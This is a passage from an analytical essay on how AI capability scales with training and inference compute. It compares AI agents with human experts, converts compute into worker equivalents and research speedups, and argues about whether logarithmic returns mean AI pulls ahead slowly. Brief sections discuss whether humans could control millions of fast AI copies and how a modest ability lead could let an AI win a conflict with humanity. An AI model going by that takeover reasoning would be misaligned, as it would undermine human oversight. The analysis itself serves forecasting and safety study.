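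Jones's own rate gives a smaller number. If a tenfold increase in training replaces a 15-fold increase in search, a 100-fold increase in training replaces a 225-fold (15²) increase in search. In an earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord wrote that each order of magnitude (OOM) of inference was often worth between 0.5 and 1 OOM of pretraining, a range that includes both results.

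*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the two numbers differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 OOMs, which is almost exactly Jones's rate.

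| Estimate | Inference that replaces 10 times the training | Inference that replaces 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 225 times |
| Ord's earlier range | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times |
| Ord's later estimate | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 630 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14 times | 210 times |

The last two rows count tokens, but a larger model uses more compute per token. Under the usual scaling recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute is 3.2 times as large, so a smaller model that generates 14 times as many tokens uses only about 4.5 times as much compute to do so. Thinking longer with a small model may therefore be more compute-efficient than the table suggests.

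None of these rates holds indefinitely. Epoch AI puts the useful range of the trade-off at a few orders of magnitude, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every period studied. Thinking longer can therefore make up for only a limited amount of missing training. The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, having trained the larger one with nine times the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using tools in conversations with customers.

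### Returns in 2026

Ord's rule amounts to 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at the AI Security Institute, allowed newer models far more tokens than testers usually do. For five of their benchmarks, they reported the average gain of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last column converts those gains to a tenfold increase:

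| Benchmark | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

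All of these are well below 30, partly because the measurements start at budgets testers already consider normal, which may be past the steepest part of the curve. On the two software benchmarks, AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, so most of the gain comes before the starting points in the table. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, since it is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

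On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from 600 times the usual budget. They couldn't run a program or test a proof to check their medical advice, and AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. Feedback from outside has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't.

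Ord's 30 points per tenfold increase is therefore best read as the rate in the steep part of the curve on tasks where reasoning helps, and it is too high as a general rule.

Newer models can also use much larger budgets before they level off. AISI wrote in March 2026 that many earlier models levelled off early on cyber tasks because they lost track of their progress, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. Since November 2025, the best models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large. As a result, the trend in cyber time horizons for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper when measured with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

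Newer models can also do the same work with less thinking. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. But McFadyen and colleagues found that this efficiency improved unevenly, and that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

Ord's broader conclusion looks weaker than it did in 2025, because he assumed that pretraining had stalled and left longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into ability. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, so the latest models are also better before they start to reason. The two sources of progress may be hard to separate, since Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has suggested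 models differ in how well they use extra tokens.

### Extra hours for people and for AI

People also do better with more time, but their scores rise along a differently shaped curve than those of AI agents. Wijk and colleagues (2024) at METR compared people and AI agents directly in *RE-Bench*, seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. The AI agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the shared starting code, and a score of 1 matched a strong reference solution.

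| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best agent scored 4 times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | the experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | the experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

These ratios imply that the experts' average score at least quadrupled as their time quadrupled from two to eight hours, since the agents' score did not fall. The experts probably spent much of the first two hours understanding the code, and so scored low at that point. The agents read the code in seconds and tested ideas more than ten times as fast, but they soon ran out of ways to improve their score.

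For the 32-hour result, Wijk and colleagues took the best of four separate eight-hour attempts by experts, and the agents also divided their time into shorter attempts. This result shows that picking the best of several people helps a lot, but not how much one person would have achieved in four working days. People's returns to more time must also diminish at some point. For example, a mathematician who has been stuck on a problem for twenty years isn't much more likely to solve it in the next twenty.

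These agents are now two years old, and models have since improved most at the long tasks these agents did badly. Today's agents may still fall behind people as the time allowed grows, but given the results of Kinniment and colleagues on METR's newer tasks, they probably do so only at much longer time budgets.

Other comparisons gave people and AI agents unequal budgets. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a benchmark from April 2025 on which machine learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The difference in time was defensible when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but the article says that models from April 2026 would probably make much better use of extra time.

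A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured people and AI working together. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and it doesn't show what either model would have done alone.

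### One model, several places on a human scale

In *RE-Bench*, the best agents were four times as good as the experts or half as good, depending on the time allowed. Converting the result to standard deviations would not remove this dependence, because the gap would still change sign between two hours and eight.

Going from 20% to 80% on a test multiplies the odds of a right answer by 16. On a benchmark with a slope between 3 and 5, that corresponds to 13 to 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's version of the index. So a hundredfold increase in the token budget can improve one model's score by almost as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3, at least where Ord's rule holds.

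At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM of effective compute, the exchange rates from Jones and Ord imply that ten times the inference compute adds 0.8 to 1.0 SDs. Suppose a new model had ten times the training compute of an old one and also used ten times as many tokens during testing. It would be 2.0 to 2.2 SDs better, and a forecaster who attributed all of that to training would get nearly double Greenblatt's rate. Comparing both models at the same token budget, and preferably at several budgets, avoids this error.

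A budget that is fair for comparing two models may not be fair for comparing a model with a person. In WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on a task that would take perhaps hundreds of dollars of human labour, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. Matching the human budget would give the agent roughly 100 times as much compute. That could raise its score by 60 points under Ord's rule, but at the rates McFadyen and colleagues found, it would add between almost nothing and 23 points.

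Longer thinking makes a model more able, but it also uses more compute on every task. A lab that lets a model use ten times as many tokens per task can do only a tenth as many tasks with the same chips. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that the first human-level systems might therefore be expensive to run, with fewer copies available at once.

Any report of a gap between AI and people should therefore include how many tokens the model used, what they cost, how long the person had and the date of the comparison. If the cost of a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a result that costs $1,000 per task today, more than many experts would charge, might cost $100 to $200 a year later.

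## Speed, copies and cost: counting AI in expert workers

A worker equivalent is the output of one human expert, so an AI system that does as much work as 1,000 experts counts as 1,000 worker equivalents. The unit is easy to picture and, unlike ranks, SDs and time horizons, it accounts for how many copies of a model a lab can run and how fast they work.

A lab can turn extra compute into more workers by running more copies of the same model. It can get faster workers by giving each copy more chips, or by training a smaller model that needs less computation per word. It can get better workers by training a more capable model or letting the model reason for longer.

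Suppose a project consists of 100 jobs that would each take a person a week. If the jobs are independent, 100 copies of an AI working at human speed finish in a week, and so does one copy working 100 times as fast. If each job needs the result of the one before, the 100 copies take 100 weeks, while the fast copy still takes one week. If one of the jobs is too hard for the AI, neither the 100 copies nor the fast copy can finish the project.

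### From a million researchers to four billion

In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt assumes that each OOM of effective compute gives 3 times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed, on top of the 1.2 SDs of quality. The example starts when AI takes over a lab's research and the lab can run 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and 50 times as fast.

Greenblatt gets 50 by multiplying four guesses: a factor of 3 for working at all hours, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for varying the compute used on each step and handing some steps to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, rounded down to 50.

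| | At the start | After 6 OOMs | As Greenblatt rounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 14.6 million | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a person | 50 | 191 | 200 |
| Worker equivalents | 1 million | 2.8 billion | 4 billion |

Both totals are on the scale of the world's population, and each worker would also be about 6 SDs above the best human.

Greenblatt expects a lab to use some of the gain to run more copies rather than put all of it into quality, because some work benefits more from extra workers than from extra intelligence. A lab that wants to train several generations of models in one year also has to keep each training run short, which favours smaller and faster models.

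The speed and number of AI copies affect safety as well as output. Greenblatt thinks people would probably be unable to control 20 million such copies with today's kinds of safeguards. Systems 4 SDs above the human range might just barely be controllable if they were slower and fewer, because people would have time to check their work.

Counting AI in worker equivalents makes copies and speed interchangeable, which overstates what the extra copies can do. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, the effect of parallel coding labour grows with roughly the square root of the number of coders. A hundred times as many coders then speed up coding only as much as making the existing coders ten times as fast. By this rule, Greenblatt's thousandfold increase in copies is equivalent to a 32-fold increase in speed. Multiplied by the fourfold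 gain in actual speed, that makes the workforce about 130 times as effective, rather than the 4,000 times implied by worker equivalents, before counting the gain in quality.

### How much faster research goes

Quality is harder to convert into workers. Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion, built for Forethought, converts it by finding the increase in staff that would speed up research by the same amount. For example, if making every researcher one standard deviation better would speed up research by a factor of 1.5, and tripling the number of researchers would do the same, then each standard deviation of quality counts as a tripling of the staff.

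If each SD of quality speeds up research 1.5-fold and is equivalent to tripling the number of researchers, a genius who speeds up research tenfold is 5.7 SDs above average and equivalent to about 500 average researchers (3^5.7). In reality, perhaps no number of average researchers could have had the genius's ideas. The model also assumes that adding workers keeps helping at the same rate however many there are, which is far too optimistic for real copies. These two errors roughly cancel if each SD of quality gives the same speedup as the one before.

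With the median parameters of Forethought's model, ten times the effective compute (one order of magnitude, or OOM) makes research go 4 times as fast. A later check put the speedup at only 2.2 times. It combined Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates a weaker expert from a stronger one with a survey of lab researchers by the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The survey implies that a lab staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. At 2.2 times per OOM, that difference corresponds to about 2.3 OOMs of effective compute.

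The check first gave 1.5 because it used the survey's figure for replacing a real lab's staff with top researchers. That figure, 2.5, is lower because real labs already employ some of the best people. So the rate depends a lot on the starting lab.

The 2.2 rate may be too low. Greenblatt's conversion uses part of each OOM for copies and speed, so a lab that put everything into quality should gain more. The rate also makes better models look like a poor investment, because doubling effective compute speeds up research by only 27%, while doubling the number of researchers in the example above speeds it up by 29%. At 4 per OOM, doubling effective compute speeds up research by 52%.

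The survey also covers only differences among people. A system smarter than anyone before it might easily find many ideas that are nearly impossible for everyone else to find, since those ideas would still be undiscovered. Returns to quality would then be larger above the human range than within it. The argument is reasonable, but there is no data on it yet.

### Research taste

AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers an unnatural way to measure quality. Its own model uses "research taste", meaning how good a researcher is at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Researchers with better taste make more progress per experiment.

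The conversion from compute to taste uses human SDs. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, at 3.7. Each SD therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by

3.7^(1/3.1) = 1.53.

An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Each standard deviation multiplies the value of the AI's experiments by a constant factor, so that value follows a power law in effective compute.

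AI Futures Project publishes the median rate inside another formula:

b = 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1) = 1.2.

Here b is how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the previous one, if only taste improves. Going by the model's equations, 0.315 measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 0.248 is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or 1.8, which is about 1.35 SDs.

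That is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs, but the two numbers aren't independent. AI Futures Project estimated its rate from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures in the past, and Greenblatt relied on the same kind of evidence. Here are the three estimates as multipliers on the pace of research:

| Estimate | Per OOM | Over 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, taste only | 1.8 | 31 |
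| Check based on the survey | 2.2 | 113 |
| Forethought, median parameters | 4 | 4,096 |

The rates differ by a little over a factor of two for one order of magnitude and by a factor of more than a hundred over six orders of magnitude. Part of the difference arises because AI Futures Project counts better coding separately.

The model also defines its milestones in SDs. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is one whose lead over the project's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher. If the best researcher is 3 SDs above the median, the AI has to be 9 SDs above it. Covering the last 6 SDs would take 4.4 OOMs at 1.35 SDs per OOM.

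At 9 SDs, the formula gives about 45 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher gets, and it's unclear whether anyone could choose experiments that much better. The only direct evidence is 12 survey responses, which suggest that an SD near the top of the human range is worth about as much as one nearer the middle. This supports the formula within that range but not beyond it. The full model caps taste, so growth eventually slows.

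A model's taste may also depend on recent experience. Researchers get taste from seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. If that is right, an AI with ten times the effective compute would still need enough new experiments to learn from.

### Experiments as a limit

A lab's chips are already busy around the clock, and if more engineers of ordinary skill would speed up its research much, it could hire them today. A million AI engineers would also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. These are strong reasons to doubt that more copies at today's level of skill would speed up research much, but they apply less to more skilled AI researchers, since a researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments. A lab with plenty of AI labour could also move to research that needs less compute.

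The AI Futures Model includes this limit by treating labour and experiments as complements. Even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by only a finite factor, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201. At the low end, going from a million to four billion coders would barely speed up research further.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also projects that research output will grow less than AI efficiency. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, while research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold.

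### The expenditure horizon

Counting workers also leaves out the resources needed to run them, so AI Futures Project gives its milestones a budget. An "automated coder", for example, has to match a project's whole human coding staff using at most 5% of the project's compute.

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that uses money directly. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and people would make equal progress. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. The measure relies on a pattern also seen in *RE-Bench*, in which agents make quick progress at first but run out of improvements sooner than people.

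METR estimated the human labour behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Contributors have reduced the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. In interviews, two of the most active contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind other contributions, corrected its estimates upward to match the interviews, and settled on 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour.

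METR then ran six AI models as agents from the record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for model use and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 saved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on what human labour is assumed to cost:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
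|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120 and reverses the ranking of the two models. METR's figure of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and most of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. The true horizons may therefore be longer.

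If an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones, whereas people keep finding others. More copies of these agents would therefore have been a poor substitute for a better agent. The contest's maintainer described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs", but would have accepted roughly 70% of them and called one change to the data loading the "coolest one" of the batch.

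A lab should also switch from an agent to people as soon as the next dollar buys more progress from people, which happens before spending reaches the agent's horizon. The money an agent saves can therefore be much less than its horizon.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. Experiments probably limit progress much more at a large lab, because testing a new training method for a leading model can cost millions of dollars, while a test in this contest takes under two minutes.

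METR estimates that people overtook Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest models in the test, once the budget passed a few thousand dollars. If newer agents keep improving as the budget grows for as long as people do, the human and AI curves will never cross and the horizon will be undefined, much as a time horizon becomes infinite when AI beats people at tasks of every length. METR would then describe agents the way it describes people, by the cost of a 1% gain.

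### Professionals working with larger models

So far the AI has worked alone. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured how much faster people work when they get a model trained with more compute. In the trial, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or with no AI. The texts took about ten minutes each without AI. Three experienced translators graded every translation, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

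For a later trial, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did longer tasks, such as revising a report or analysing a test, again with one of 13 models or none. These are the changes for each tenfold increase in training compute:

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | about 6% less, not significant |
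| Quality of the result | up 0.25 points out of 7 | no change |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | up 16.1% | up $0.22, not significant |

The standard error of the 6% estimate is almost as large as the 6% itself. The 95% interval runs from about 16% less time to 6% more, so the second trial's result is consistent with the first trial's, but also with no effect.

If each OOM cuts a translator's time by 12.3%, one OOM lets a translator do the work of 1.14 translators, and three OOMs the work of about 1.5. In Greenblatt's example, one OOM multiplies worker equivalents by 3.75, and three OOMs by 53. The gain is much smaller in Merali's trials because a person still has to read, check and correct the AI's work, and that person's time limits the output. Once an AI can do the whole task unaided, the number of worker equivalents depends on how many copies someone can afford to run.

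The gain also depends on who uses the model. Translators who had been slower than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. A conversion into expert workers should use a figure closer to 4.9%.

The quality scores in the larger trial show the effect of human users most clearly. On the analytical tasks, Merali also had experts grade the models' own answers. Those grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they improved on the weak models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. A forecaster who measured only the assisted workers would conclude that more compute does not improve quality.

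The second paper reports that each year of model progress cuts task time by 8%, and attributes 56% of this to compute and the rest to better algorithms. But the yearly estimate counts people without AI as having a model from November 2022, so it partly reflects the gain from having any AI at all. The compute estimate excludes those people, so the two rates are hard to compare and the split between compute and algorithms is unreliable.

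The paper also finds that access to AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Yet people with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on tasks that took people without it 27 minutes, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With fixed pay per task, finishing in 9% less time should raise earnings per minute by about 10%. Much of the 81% probably comes from averaging individual rates, since a few people who finished very quickly can pull up that average.

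Merali's forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade starts from the 81% figure. It compounds this with 8% annual savings over five years to reach a gain of 175% on each affected task, then multiplies by the share of tasks AI affects (19.9%) and labour's share of costs (57%). Starting from 10% instead lowers the result to about 8%.

### From faster tasks to final output

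Saving time on one task may not increase an employer's final output, because work that finishes early can still wait for an approval, a meeting or a colleague's part of the job. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that matched survey answers from Danish workers in occupations such as software development, accounting and teaching to records of their hours and pay. AI users saved 3% of their time on average, and only 3 to 7% of the productivity gains appeared in their pay.

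Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* suggests that experiments overstate the gains from AI because they use narrow, well-defined tasks, tell people to use AI and often train them first. In ordinary jobs, workers decide when to use it, and may choose a weak model or the wrong task. Only 36% of workers in a survey by the consulting firm BCG felt properly trained.

Pay is an imperfect measure of output because employers can keep the gain. The Danish data also predate AI agents that could do hours of work alone. Still, the 3% saving is far below the 31% that translators saved with AI in Merali's first trial, although both figures are for people using chatbots.

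## Do logarithmic returns mean that AI pulls away slowly?

Chess ratings, benchmark indices and IQ estimates all rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Many people conclude that AI will pull away from humans only gradually, however fast labs add compute. Their argument has three premises:

1. Ability rises with the logarithm of compute.
2. Effective compute grows at most exponentially, meaning by the same factor each year.
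3. Practical advantage is proportional to ability.

If compute grows by the same factor each year, it gains the same number of OOMs each year, so ability rises by the same amount. Suppose an AI is level with the best human today. At 1.4 OOMs a year and Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, it would be 1.7 SDs ahead after one year and 17 SDs ahead after ten. If practical advantage is proportional to the gap in ability, it would also grow tenfold between the first year and the tenth. People would see the gap widen steadily and have some time to adjust.

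The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who expects AI to pull away quickly must reject at least one of them. The weakest premise is that practical advantage is proportional to ability, but the other two also have problems.

### Whether the logarithm belongs to the world or to the score

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that compute has poor returns. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, halving the test loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute required then grows with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. The data required grows with the 11th power of accuracy, and model size with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical if the resources it needs grow that steeply. Ord thinks better algorithms don't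 change how steeply compute grows. If they cut the compute needed for every level of accuracy to a third, the next doubling of accuracy would still take about a million times more than the last.

The figure of a million depends on which loss is being halved. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible part of the loss halves with about 90 times the compute. The total loss of a modern model can't halve, because the irreducible part is more than half of it. Ord points out that their curve is even worse than a power law, but a fixed irreducible term would give the curve that shape no matter how much the model was learning.

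Results outside language modelling are better evidence. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in five fields, some going back to the 1950s. They fitted each set of results in two ways, first as a straight line in the logarithm of compute and then as a power law:

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | R², logarithmic | R², power law |
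|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Offshore oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The gains reflect better algorithms as well as faster hardware, because the programs that used more compute were usually newer. The protein result comes from only five programs. Thompson and colleagues left three other companies out of the oil analysis because they had too little data on them or didn't trust the data.

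Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power. That is a fair description of the past, but the power laws fit about as well. (The two R² values aren't strictly comparable, since one fit predicts the result and the other its logarithm.) The fits are hard to tell apart because the results cover a narrow range, over which almost any smooth curve looks straight. At NOAA, the US weather agency, the average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. With nine more OOMs of computing power, the logarithmic line would reach zero error, which is impossible, while the power law would leave an error of about 1.4°F.

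In chess, returns to compute look logarithmic because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the expected ratio of game points by four, so programs whose Elo rose logarithmically with compute improved by a power law when measured by that ratio. By Whitfill and colleagues' exponent, language models also improve by a power law when measured by task length, and a million times more effective compute would multiply that length by about 530.

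In weather forecasting, however, the logarithmic pattern seems to be a feature of the world rather than of the measure chosen. By Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, at 2017 levels of compute, three-day forecasts were off by 3.0°F and seven-day forecasts by 5.0°F, so each further day added about half a degree of error. Ten times the compute removes a third of a degree, which is equivalent to about 16 hours of extra warning. Warning time, a physical quantity that people care about, therefore also rises with the logarithm of compute.

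Chaos explains logarithmic returns well. Small errors in a forecaster's estimate of today's weather grow by a roughly constant factor each day. Halving the initial error therefore adds a fixed number of hours before the forecast becomes useless, while doubling the resolution of a weather model takes about eight times the compute. When errors grow this way, returns diminish in any unit tied to how far ahead people can plan.

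Many scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, but this is a law of nature only in some fields. It also describes only existing methods. Ord notes that people become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, which suggests that some other way of learning gets much more from the same resources. A lab that found one could see a sudden jump in ability, because it would already have enormous data centres to run it on.

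### Whether growth is speeding up

The assumption that compute grows at most exponentially looks less safe now that AI helps to write algorithms, which also count toward effective compute. It looked safe until recently because nobody can multiply spending on chips by an ever larger factor each year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on this so far. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is roughly the logarithm of effective compute, so gaining twice as many points a year means gaining twice as many orders of magnitude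 of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 25-fold a year, it would now be growing 625-fold (25²).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

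In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. In the table in the first section, algorithms contribute 0.78 of the 1.40 OOMs of effective compute gained each year, and hardware and spending contribute the rest. If that remainder stays the same, doubling the total requires 2.18 OOMs a year from algorithms, or 2.8 times the current rate, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally and a lab has no extra compute for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of 2.8, or about eightfold. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

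A single doubling of the pace wouldn't refute the argument for slow divergence, because ability would still rise in a straight line, though a steeper one. The line would curve upwards only if the pace kept increasing.

The blogger nostalgebraist suspects in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI assistance has not been compounding. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 was mostly at OpenAI, which was first to train reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's models show no such acceleration in 2024 but a similar one, also about twofold, in late 2025. If AI assistance were compounding, one might expect the frontier to have sped up twice and to be moving four times as fast as before. Instead, each lab's pace has doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could simply be the gain from reasoning training arriving later.

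This explanation fits the public data well. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. It disagrees about what is sustaining the faster pace now, but its reasons are redacted. METR has seen evidence that nostalgebraist hasn't, which is some reason to trust its view, but one year of data can't show whether the pace will rise again.

How quickly AI pulls away depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. In the AI Futures Project's model, if only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up ever more gradually. If each doubling instead took 0.8 times as long as the last, and the first took a year, all the doublings would fit into five years. Effective compute would head towards infinity by the end of that period, and so would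 its logarithm. Logarithmic returns greatly slow ordinary growth, but only physical limits can restrain growth of this kind.

Those limits are real but distant. People who have tried to estimate them guess that chips could improve by about 5 OOMs before they hit the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Algorithms might have another 5 OOMs left, though that figure is especially speculative. Data centres use around 1% of electricity, so power could supply 2 more OOMs without large economic growth. The total is 12 OOMs, which would last almost nine years at 1.4 OOMs a year, or a little over four at twice that pace.

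Data could become a constraint sooner. Under the usual scaling recipe, a tenfold increase in training compute requires about three times as much data. Language models learned most of what they know from text written by people, which contains few examples of reasoning beyond the human level. In mathematics and programming, a lab can generate new problems and check the answers by computer, but in geology or urban planning, somebody has to go out and collect data. So growth may stay fast in some fields and slow down in others.

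### An IQ of 1,000 and a lead of 100 points

The rate of 50 IQ points per OOM leads to two conclusions that seem to conflict. The first is that AI will not reach an IQ in the thousands in the next few years. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 OOMs, or nearly two decades at the one OOM a year that the rate's supporters assume. The 12 OOMs discussed above would run out first, at an IQ of about 700. Even a civilisation that captured all of the Sun's energy might have only 25 OOMs more computation than today's chips, which would add 1,250 points.

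Yet the same rate gives a lead of 100 points in two years, which may be enough to win any conflict. For a typical IQ question, a person's chance of answering correctly rises from 10% to 90% over 50 points, which multiplies the odds by 81. A lead of 100 points multiplies them by 81², or about 6,600. On some problems, the weaker side would then succeed 1.2% of the time and the stronger side 98.8%. If the stronger side can choose what the conflict is about, it can choose one that depends on such problems.

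Both conclusions follow because only differences matter on this scale. In a line of ten opponents with IQs from 100 to 1,000, each would reliably beat the one before. An AI needs to be only one place ahead of humanity to have a decisive lead, and being nine places ahead gains it nothing more in a contest with people.

The two conclusions also hold at a different rate. At Greenblatt's 18 points per OOM and 1.4 OOMs a year, an AI would need four years to gain 100 points. An IQ of 1,000 would take 50 OOMs, far beyond any physical limit. Four years is easier to prepare for than two, but governments usually need much longer to agree on rules.

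### What a steady lead is worth

Contests show most directly why advantage isn't proportional to ability. At 242 Elo points per OOM, a player with ten times the compute of an otherwise equal opponent expects to score 80% instead of 50%. With 100 times the compute it expects to score 94%, and with 1,000 times, 98.5%. The advantage in games won grows quickly at first and then almost stops, with nearly all of it coming from the first two OOMs. In a single winner-take-all contest, a modest lead in ability therefore provides most of the advantage.

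Problems that nobody can solve below a certain level of ability are another objection. The IQ curve allows a rough calculation of how many people could replace a smarter mind. Take a problem that an AI solves half of the time, and suppose that people try it independently and would recognise a right answer:

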